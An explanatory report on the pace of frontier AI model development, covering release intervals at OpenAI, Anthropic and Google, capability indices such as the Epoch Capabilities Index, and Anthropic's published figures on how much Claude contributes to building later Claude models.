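# How fast AI labs can build successor models when AI does part of the research

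## What fills the time between one model and the next

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each lab is nearly always working on a successor model, one intended to be more capable than a model it built earlier. Until recently people did almost all of this work. The labs now hand part of it to their existing models, which write code, run experiments and analyse results. If this help shortens the time to the next model, and the next model helps more than the last, AI progress could speed up considerably.

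It is hard to tell from release dates how much time a lab needs between models. A lab can release models more often without building any of them faster, and it can build better models but not release them for months. It can also give a new name to a model that is hardly better than the old one.

### From an idea to a released model

Work on a model starts with research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, break this stage into four activities: coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. An idea may be a new way to filter training data or a change to the network's structure. Researchers try it on small models first, because small runs are cheap. A method that helps a small model can still fail on a large one. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic cites this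 as one reason why more productive researchers do not bring equally faster progress: promising ideas still need tests at scale, and those tests take computing power. (A system card is the document in which a lab describes its tests of a new model.)

Once the lab has settled on a design, it pretrains a neural network to predict text, and often images and sound, from a very large body of data. Pretraining occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months and produces a base model. Post-training then makes the base model useful, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on the international scientific report of that name, reports that gains in capability come increasingly from post-training.

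Next the lab evaluates the model. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it ran its full set of safety tests, had testers probe the model for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card*. Staff at the lab often start using the model during this period. A model's internal availability is the date from which most staff can use it, and its development cycle is the time from the start of work to a usable model. Public release comes last, and it can be partial. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, who were to use it to secure their own software.

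Some of these stages have to happen in order. A lab cannot post-train a base model until it has pretrained it, and the last safety tests need a model that is close to final. If researchers make a discovery halfway through a pretraining run, they cannot easily add it to that run. It has to wait for the next one unless post-training can use it.

Much of the remaining work overlaps. Outside testers received an early snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview, so evaluation began before the model was final. While a model trains, researchers are already working on its successor. Chips are the main limit on this overlap, because experiments, pretraining, post-training and everyday use by staff all draw on the same supply.

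AI help shortens some stages more than others. A model that writes code in minutes can cut weeks from the design of experiments, where Chan and colleagues see significant gains from coding agents. It shortens pretraining much less, at least until someone finds a more efficient way to train, because the length of a run depends on the number of chips and the size of the network.

### Three clocks

"Pace" can refer to three quantities. The first is the release interval, the time between two public releases by the same lab. The second is the time between better models becoming available inside the lab. The third is the rate of capability gain, which is how much the lab's best model improves in a month or a year on a fixed scale.

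The time between models can be much shorter than the time needed to build one. For example, a hypothetical lab has four teams that each take 24 weeks to build a model. If the teams start six weeks apart and each begins a new model as soon as it finishes one, the lab will finish a model every six weeks once the first is done.

| Team | Starts | First model ready | Second model ready |
|---|---|---|---|
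| A | week 0 | week 24 | week 48 |
| B | week 6 | week 30 | week 54 |
| C | week 12 | week 36 | week 60 |
| D | week 18 | week 42 | week 66 |

From week 24 onward, a model appears every six weeks. With team A alone, the interval would be 24 weeks, so an outsider who only counted releases would see a fourfold speed-up, even though every model still takes 24 weeks to build.

Capability need not rise any faster either. Say the lab's know-how improves by one unit a week and each model captures what the lab knew when work on it began. A lone team would then bring out a model 24 units better than the last one every 24 weeks. The four teams bring out models that are six units better every six weeks. Users get smaller steps more often, and after a year both labs have climbed at the same rate. (In practice the four teams would also have to share chips, so a lab that wanted to stagger its work like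 this would need more of them or would have to train smaller models.)

Staggering also affects how much a new model can help build the next ones. When team A finishes its first model in week 24, team B is already three quarters of the way through its own, team C is halfway and team D is a quarter in. They can use the new model only for their remaining work. The first successor built with its help from start to finish is team A's next model, which arrives in week 48. A lab with a single team that has cut its cycle to 12 weeks releases half as often as the staggered lab, but it needs only 12 weeks instead of 24 to build a complete successor with a finished model's help.

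A lab's public releases do not always track its internal progress. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model stated that it did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. A lab can also advance without a release, by holding back a better model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump, at Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. He argues that this explanation no longer works once the company's recent internal models are included, and that the trend then looks faster.

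### New bases and old bases

A lab can build a successor model by pretraining a new base from scratch or by further training a base it already has. Further training skips pretraining, the longest single run, so a lab can produce several such models while a new base is still being pretrained.

Version numbers don't reliably show whether a lab has trained a new base model or refined an existing one. GPT-5.5 was the first base that OpenAI had fully retrained since GPT-4.5, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* (2026). By that account, GPT-5 was not a fully retrained base, despite its whole new number. DataNorth AI's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5* describes GPT-5.1 through 5.4 as refinements of the same base. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so OpenAI went about fourteen months between new bases and released other models in the meantime.

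The refinements still brought measurable gains. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score, Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at 150.0 and GPT-5.4, released seven months later, at 156.5. If DataNorth AI is right that these models share a base, OpenAI gained those 6.5 points without a new pretraining run. GPT-5.5, which has a new base, came seven weeks after GPT-5.4 and scored 158.7, a further gain of 2.2 points. The uncertainty ranges of those two models overlap, so this scale does not show a clear jump from the new base.

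A single model can also be released under more than one name. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as "two configurations of a new large language model", one with extra safeguards and one without some of them. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro also share an underlying model. Counting product names would therefore give four models instead of two.

### Measuring how much better a model is

To say that capability is rising faster, one needs a scale. Two are in common use, and they start from opposite ends.

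A lab can improve its models by using more computing power for training or by finding algorithms that get more out of the same power. Effective compute is the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, defines the step between an earlier and a later model as the factor by which a team would have had to increase its compute to match the later model using only the algorithms available at the time of the earlier one. The definition allows the team about three months to adapt those algorithms to the larger scale. If the later model used twice the compute, and its algorithms needed half as much compute for the same performance, the step is 2 × 2 = 4.

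The definition makes speed-ups easy to express. METR asked its forecasters about a threefold acceleration, which it defined as two years in which effective compute grows by as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. It is harder to decide when two models perform equally well. Earlier work compared how well models predict text, but that measure misses most of what post-training adds. METR instead imagined a panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value. This is a reasonable way to define the concept, but it does not produce a number that anyone can look up.

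The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, starts from test results. No single benchmark can cover several years of progress, since early models score near zero on the hard ones and recent models score near 100% on the easy ones. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solve this with a method similar to one that educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. They place models and benchmarks on a single scale and work out both sets of positions together. In the version that Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

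1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty level. When C equals D the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities from benchmark scores alone and makes no assumption about a model's release date, its maker or the compute behind it. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included.

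Epoch AI fixed the ECI scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models are meaningful. How much a difference changes a model's score on a benchmark depends on that benchmark's slope. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but a model that moves from 145 to 150 on the ECI should go from 49% to 59% on WeirdML and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

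From September 2024 to mid-2026, the best score on the index rose by about 14 points a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, or one point roughly every 26 days. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that, when the index launched, five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete. If that still held, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months.

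On this scale, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5.0 points higher than Opus 4.5, which was released 73 days earlier. Opus 4.7 followed 70 days after Opus 4.6 and scored 1.0 point higher, well within the margin of error. The two intervals were nearly the same, but the first measured gain was five times the second. GPT-5.1 was released fourteen weeks after GPT-5 and had essentially the same score.

Anthropic runs its own version of the ECI, the AECI, to place its models on a trend and check whether the slope changes. The Mythos Preview system card describes a dataset of about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. AECI and ECI scores are not comparable because few tests link the internal and public results. To look for acceleration, Anthropic takes only its models that set a new high, fits one straight line to the earlier ones and another to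 the later ones, and divides the later slope by the earlier slope.

That ratio is based on a few data points and depends heavily on where you split them. For the period up to Claude Mythos Preview, it ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. That model's score was also uncertain because most of the available benchmarks were too easy for it. I would trust the direction of such a result more than its size.

A steeper slope also reflects the help of earlier models. Any AI contribution to Claude Mythos Preview came from the models before it, and Anthropic notes that Mythos Preview's own contribution can only show up in its successors.

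### When a new model starts to help

This delay matters because of a possible feedback loop. A lab uses a new model for research, the research yields better training software, and that software yields a more capable model, which then does more of the research. Chan and colleagues add that many copies of such a model could work in parallel around the clock, although a shortage of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into real research could weaken the effect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how strong the loop already is at one company. The loop's speed depends on when the lab's researchers get the model, and customers may get it much earlier or later. For example, two labs might each need 24 weeks to build a model and release their current models on the same day. If one gives its model to its researchers as soon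 as it is ready and the other waits eight weeks, the first lab's model can help build a complete successor within 24 weeks, while the second's takes 32. The waiting periods discussed in late 2026 would affect this delay by barring a lab for a fixed time from using a new model to improve later ones.

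## The public release record from GPT-3 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, 33 months later. In 2026 it released GPT-5.4 four weeks after GPT-5.3 Codex. The implied 36-fold speed-up means very little because GPT-4 was a new generation, whereas GPT-5.4 was one of several refinements.

The table lists the three labs' main releases, meaning each new version name at or near the top of a lab's range. It leaves out small models, "Pro" settings, updates under an old name, and Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use. Most dates up to August 2026 come from Epoch AI and can differ from those in a lab's own announcements. "By" means that a model was out no later than the date given.

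| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–22 | GPT-3 (11 Jun 2020), GPT-3.5 (30 Nov 2022) | none | none |
| 2023 | GPT-4 (14 Mar), GPT-4 Turbo (6 Nov) | Claude 1 (14 Mar), Claude 2 (11 Jul), Claude 2.1 (21 Nov) | PaLM 2 (17 May), Gemini 1.0 Pro (13 Dec) |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (13 May), o1 (17 Dec) | Claude 3 Opus (29 Feb), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 Jun) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (14 May), Gemini 2.0 Flash (11 Dec) |
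| 2025 | GPT-4.5 (27 Feb), o3 (16 Apr), GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5.1 (13 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb), Opus 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | Gemini 2.0 Pro (5 Feb), Gemini 2.5 Pro (31 Mar), Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov) |
| 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (5 Feb), GPT-5.4 (5 Mar), GPT-5.5 (23 Apr), GPT-5.6 Sol (9 Jul), GPT-6 Astra (by early Nov), GPT-6.2 Astra (by 17 Nov) | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 Jun), Opus 5 (24 Jul), Opus 5.5 (late Sep), Fable 5.1 (by early Nov), Fable 5.2 (9 Nov) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb), Gemini 3.5 Flash (19 May), Gemini 3.6 Flash (21 Jul), Gemini 3.7 Flash (13 Aug), Gemini 4 (by 19 Nov) |

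The date for Fable 5.2 comes from Voss (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*.

By this count, all three labs now release models more often. OpenAI's average interval between releases fell from 72 days in 2025 to 53 days in 2026, up to mid-August. Anthropic's fell from 104 days to 48, and Google's from 114 to 67. Individual intervals vary a lot. Opus 4.8 came 42 days after Opus 4.7, and Fable 5 followed 12 days later.

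Labs release new whole-number versions much less often. OpenAI took 33 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4, 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and between 12 and 15 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6. Anthropic's intervals lengthened at first, from 4 months between Claude 1 and Claude 2 to 8 months for Claude 3 and 15 months for Claude 4, then shortened to 13 months for the first Claude 5 model. Google has released a new Gemini generation about once a year since December 2023. Version numbers are a poor guide to development time, but these intervals show no sign that any lab is approaching a new generation every few months.

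### Why published counts disagree

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counted 67 flagship releases by seven companies from March 2023 to July 2026. Pooled across the companies, the average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. If that trend continued, a new frontier model would come out every day by about 2029.

Segreto points out that most of this is a composition effect. When labs release independently, their rates add up, so seven labs that each release a model every 56 days together produce one every 8 days. The pooled gap shrinks whenever another company joins, even if no company gets any faster. Counting lab by lab, Segreto still finds a large change. Anthropic's average gap fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35. (Segreto also gives 29 months for the interval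 from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That figure fits GPT-4 to GPT-5, and the earlier interval was 33 months.)

These gaps are shorter than the ones in the table above because Segreto counts more models as releases. For example, OpenAI made four main releases in the 210 days from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6, an average of 53 days. If GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.5 Instant also count, there were six, and the average drops to 35 days. Both of those models scored well below OpenAI's best model at the time.

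SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) reached a different conclusion in June, that two labs are speeding up and three are not. It tested a remark by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. Mollick had suggested that labs with AI that could improve itself even a little should ship faster, and that this was happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI. SwiftAlerts counted publicly available flagships and major version changes since early 2023 and found 13 for Anthropic, 11 for OpenAI, 8 for Google, 7 for Meta and 5 for DeepSeek. In the latest four quarters, Anthropic had 6, roughly triple its earlier rate, and OpenAI had 5, more than double its earlier rate. Google had 4 after a late burst, DeepSeek had 2 and Meta had none.

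With counts this small, one or two doubtful cases can determine whether a lab appears to be speeding up. The rule is also hard to apply, because SwiftAlerts says it excludes point releases but lists GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 as examples of releases that count. SwiftAlerts also concedes that more money, better management or a decision to ship more often would produce the same curves as self-improvement.

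The next table applies several rules to Epoch AI's dates and scores to compare the year to 13 August 2025 with the year to 13 August 2026. Models that a lab released on the same day count as one.

| What counts as a release | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any model with an ECI score | 10 → 9 | 4 → 10 | 11 → 9 |
| A main release, as listed above | 4 → 6 | 3 → 7 | 3 → 5 |
| A model that beat the lab's own best ECI score | 5 → 5 | 4 → 6 | 5 → 3 |
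| A new whole number | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |

Only Anthropic sped up under each of the first three rules. OpenAI sped up if one counts only main releases but not if one counts all releases, because it had also released many models the year before. Google sped up or slowed down depending on the rule. Anthropic's result in the third row is weaker than it looks because Epoch AI's list omits Claude Mythos Preview. Including that model would reduce Anthropic's six records to five at most, since Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were both less capable than it.

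Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, wrote in November that Google "continues to accelerate its release cadence" with Gemini 4 Neon, but called the gain in intelligence small. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) wrote that the model had improved impressively on their own benchmark but was still overrated.

### More releases without faster progress

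A lab can release more models without improving any faster by staggering development, as described earlier, or by waiting less before it publishes. Suppose a lab's know-how improves steadily and it releases its latest work every 100 days. On average, its public model is 50 days old. If it switches to releasing every 50 days, the average age falls to 25 days. At 14 ECI points a year, that 25-day difference is about one point. Users see progress speed up briefly during the switch, then return to the old rate.

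Segreto suspects that the gaps between releases have shortened recently in part because labs now ship improvements as point releases instead of saving them for a big annual flagship. Labs can make that change only once, so halving the gaps again would need a different cause, such as faster training runs or automated research.

The summer of 2026 shows that frequent releases don't always raise the best public score. Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on the ECI on 9 June. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released models with ECI scores on five more days up to 13 August, but none of these models beat Fable 5. By then the best public score was two points below Epoch AI's trend line.

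Although these models didn't advance the frontier, some may have been worth releasing because they were cheaper or better at a particular job.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

To check whether capability itself has sped up, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepared its data in four ways:

- Record models only, with one data point for each model that beat all earlier ones.
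- Numbered mainline models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without minor variants.
- The best score available on each day, which stays flat until the next record.
- A daily score on a straight line drawn from each record to the next.

The fourth version removes most of the distortion caused by changes in how often labs release models. If a lab's know-how rises steadily, its records lie on the same straight line whether it publishes three models or thirty. This version also gives each day the same weight, however many releases fall near it. In the third version, the best score rises in steps, so smaller and more frequent steps can look like a speed-up.

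Frequent releases still have some effect after interpolation, because benchmark scores are noisy and a lab that tests more models has more chances of a lucky result. Since September 2024, the average new record has beaten the previous one by about two ECI points, but the 90% range around a recent top score extends about three points in either direction, so some of the records are probably not real improvements.

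Epoch AI then fitted eight kinds of curve to each dataset, from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. To test each kind, it fitted the curve to the data up to an early cut-off and checked how well the curve predicted later models, then moved the cut-off forward by one observation and repeated the test. It judged the curves mainly by their prediction error over the six months after each cut-off.

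Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index built from mathematics benchmarks. Across the three, the trend was best described by two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which spend extra computation working through a problem before they answer. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump and then progress about two to three times as fast. The broad conclusions held in all four versions of the data, so a higher release rate cannot fully explain the acceleration. However, several other upward-bending curves predicted almost as well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

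A fourth measure, built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. On this benchmark, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. The measure also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in trend hard to detect. The three measures that showed acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics. These fields suit reinforcement learning well because computers can check answers automatically, so progress in other abilities may have accelerated less.

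Epoch AI measured a rate of 14 points a year from September 2024 for reasoning models, but only 6 for non-reasoning models. The break in the trend came about a year before the period in which METR finds Anthropic speeding up, so it fits a new training method much better than it fits models helping to build their successors.

### Has the public trend bent again?

From September 2024 to June 2026, the public ECI records look like one straight line. Before GPT-5's release in August 2025, a new record came every 66 days on average and added 2.7 points. After it, a record came every 44 days and added 1.8 points. Records came more often but each added less, so the frontier rose by about 15 points a year in both periods.

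This comparison depends heavily on the dividing point. If the dividing point is GPT-5 Pro, released two months later with nearly the same score, the rate goes from 13 points a year to 18. A modest acceleration could easily go undetected in data like these.

The scores from November 2026 are higher than Epoch AI's trend line predicted. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 169 for GPT-6 Astra. The trend line predicted 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction range of about 164 to 174. Fable 5.2's score was at the top of that range, six points above the line and about five months ahead of it.

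Some of that lead may come from changes in the scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* had scored GPT-6 Astra at 166, three points lower than the newsletter did. If the same revision raised Fable 5.2's score, the comparable figure would be about 171, well inside the range. A single model also can't establish a new slope.

High scores also don't translate directly into useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from work done at Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top the index.

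### How far the public record lags

The best available measure of the gap between internal and public models covers Anthropic. METR charted the AECI scores of the company's models, dating each internal model from when it became available inside the company. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* compares the best internal and best public scores on each day from late February to late September 2026 and finds an average gap of about 5 AECI points. Accounting for the period when Fable was withdrawn from the public raises the average to 5.4, and another variant of the calculation gives 4.5.

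Converting AECI points into months requires a rate measured in AECI, so the public ECI's rate of 14 points a year cannot be used. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic's own fit had AECI rising by 15.5 points a year before Opus 4.5. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) reads METR's more recent trend as 29 points a year, nearly double the earlier rate. This is consistent with METR's estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

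| Average gap | At the old rate (15.5 a year) | At the faster rate (29 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 points | 3.5 months | 1.9 months |
| 5 points | 3.9 months | 2.1 months |
| 5.4 points | 4.2 months | 2.2 months |

The conversion assumes that five points represent the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. If that holds, the public was about four months behind at the pace of 2024 and 2025, but Anthropic now makes that much progress in about two months.

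The delay before public release averaged two months but varied between models. Staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in late February, about fifteen weeks before the public got Fable 5, the first generally available model of that class. The gap was sometimes small. dprkay notes that two internal models had the same dates as public ones and scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, or about three weeks of progress at the faster rate.

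AECI can also fail to measure what makes an internal model valuable. Anthropic's internal-only Model 2 scored just 1.5 points above Mythos 5. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks this understates Model 2's lead, because Anthropic built it for internal use and may not have given it broad general skills. He points to a much larger improvement on a test of how well it can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. That test seems more relevant to the pace of AI research than a general benchmark score.

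If every model came out two months after staff got it, each public release date would be two months late, but the intervals between releases would be right. A growing delay makes the public intervals too long. If one model comes out a month after staff get it and the next comes out three months after, the public interval is two months longer than the internal one. A lab that is speeding up could therefore look steady from outside.

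Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the delay before public release to grow. Public release takes work that internal research doesn't need, such as building misuse filters and product interfaces, dealing with lawyers and training the model to make slides. As research speeds up, a lab gives up more progress by doing that work. Even an unchanged delay would leave public models further behind, since two months of progress is 2.6 AECI points at the old rate and 4.8 at the faster one.

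Fear of misuse may have the same effect. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that staff at both companies worry that their newest models are too dangerous to release. The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that holding back public models widens the gap between public and internal models unless the lab also slows its internal work. If the companies keep their best models to themselves, release dates will become a poor guide to what their researchers are using.

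### A base rate for the next model

The record supports an estimate of about seven weeks between a main release by OpenAI or Anthropic and the same company's next one. Nine such intervals ended between January and mid-August 2026, and they averaged 50 days. Five lasted between six and ten weeks, but the shortest was 12 days and the longest 77. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so an average interval would put its next main release at the end of December, and an interval as long as the longest would put it in late January 2027.

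The next model may be barely better than the last. At 14 ECI points a year, the public frontier takes a little over four months to gain five points, which is the size of the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Reaching a new whole version number has recently taken 11 to 15 months.

Capability forecasts are much less certain than the steady trend line suggests. For early December 2026, the line gives a score of 169, with a 90% prediction range of 165 to 175. That range is equivalent to being between three months behind the trend and five months ahead of it, so the error is about as large as the four-month interval.

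## Anthropic's use of Claude to build later Claude models

Anthropic has published the most detailed public evidence of how much AI contributes to building a new model, which can't be determined from release dates. Its figures cover how much its staff rely on Claude to build the next Claude.

### Where Claude saves time

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* splits the work of building a model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next). According to Anthropic, Claude can now do most well-defined work of both kinds, but people are still much better at choosing goals.

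The gains are largest when someone has set the goal in advance. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so it doesn't mean that real training runs can go 52 times faster.

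Claude also cuts delays during training. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. An engineer would normally have needed two to three days. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded without correction 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another Claude model judged the results.

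Claude has carried out at least one research project almost from start to finish. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents study whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

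Judgment is harder to test. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen the wrong next step, showed models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

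Claude mostly shortens the time needed to write, debug and run experiments. It does much less to shorten large training runs, which take weeks. People can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so code now waits for review. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change first. Anthropic estimates that this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website.

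### What the published figures count

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Merged lines of code that Anthropic attributes to Claude | low single digits (before February 2025) | over 80% (May 2026) |
| Code contributions written by Claude | no comparable figure | over 90% (September 2026) |
| Code per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | 2.5× (late 2025), 5.8× (early 2026), 8× (spring 2026) | over 45× (summer 2026) |
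| AI research and development led by Claude | under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

The 80% figure covers only lines merged into production code. It is conservative, because Anthropic can't trace every line that Claude wrote and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. Company leaders had earlier given figures of 90% or more, which included scripts and experimental code. When the chief executive, Dario Amodei, first said that AI was writing 90% of the code, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the share of merged lines nearer 50%, and found 90% plausible only if throwaway scripts were counted too.

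The newer 90% figure comes from Anthropic's securities filing, and Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) also reported it. The filing refers to contributions to the codebase, which may not be the same measure as merged lines, so the rise from 80% to 90% is approximate. The 45-fold figure comes from the same filing, according to *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) by the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

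Anthropic describes the baseline for the eightfold figure in two ways, as 2024 and as 2021 to 2025. This makes little difference, because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. Output rose by a factor of 1.4 from the first quarter of 2026 to the second and then, much more surprisingly, by a factor of more than 5 in a single quarter. One likely reason is that engineers now run many agents at once. About 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

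The 26% figure, from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, is an attempt to measure research as a whole instead of code. It uses a scale developed by Epoch AI and ratings by Anthropic's own models. Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous. (KSL gives the starting point as 1% in March instead of under 1% in February.) The share of work Claude leads doesn't directly measure how much faster research is going, because people might have finished that work just as quickly.

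Anthropic has also asked its staff how much more they get done with Claude. For Claude Opus 4.5, the median answer among heavy users was 2 times and the mean was over 3, according to wunan, a LessWrong user citing the system card. For Opus 4.6, 16 people gave answers from 1.3 to 8 times, with a mean of about 2.5. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff about Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times what they could have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

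### From more code to more research

Writing eight times as much code doesn't mean doing eight times as much research, partly because AI may take more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, described below, ten developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they couldn't. The extra code may also do new things that hardly matter. Thomas Kwa (2026) gives examples from METR, where he is a researcher, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks.

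In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would probably never have spent four years of an engineer's time on it, so the fixes, though useful, saved the company much less than four years of work. Redwood Research gives this kind of easily produced, low-value code as the reason engineers whose code is 90% AI-written may still be less than twice as productive.

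Even if every new line were useful, coding is only part of a researcher's job. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week coding and 20 hours thinking, reading results and talking to colleagues. If coding becomes eight times faster, the same work takes 2.5 + 20 = 22.5 hours, a speed-up of 1.8. If coding took no time, the work would still take 20 hours, so faster coding alone can at most double this researcher's output. In general, if coding was a share β of the work, Amdahl's law gives a limit of 1/(1 − β).

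Kwa nevertheless estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He defines uplift strictly: an uplift of 2 means that AI is as useful as having every researcher work twice as fast at everything. His simplest model is a Cobb-Douglas function, which economists often use to describe output that depends on several inputs:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

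If coding was half of the work (β = 0.5) and code output rises eightfold while other work stays the same, the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

This exceeds the limit of 2 because, in the function, extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. For example, a researcher unsure which of five ideas is best can code and test all five. Kwa then varies how easily one kind of work can replace the other. He assumes researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research.

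| How easily code replaces other work (elasticity) | Coding speed-up needed for 8× the code | Time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poorly) | 23× | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 (easily) | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift is nearly the same whether code is a good or poor replacement for other work, because two effects cancel out. If code is a poor replacement, researchers spend less time on it, so they could have reached eight times the output only if coding had become extremely fast, which would have freed many hours for other work. If code is a good replacement, they spend most of their time on it, and a smaller speed-up would have been enough to produce the same output.

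The effects cancel only when code output has risen about sevenfold or eightfold. With the 45-fold figure for the summer of 2026, the same equations give an uplift between 3.7 and 12. Kwa's method worked well for one quarter but can't give a precise estimate for the latest one.

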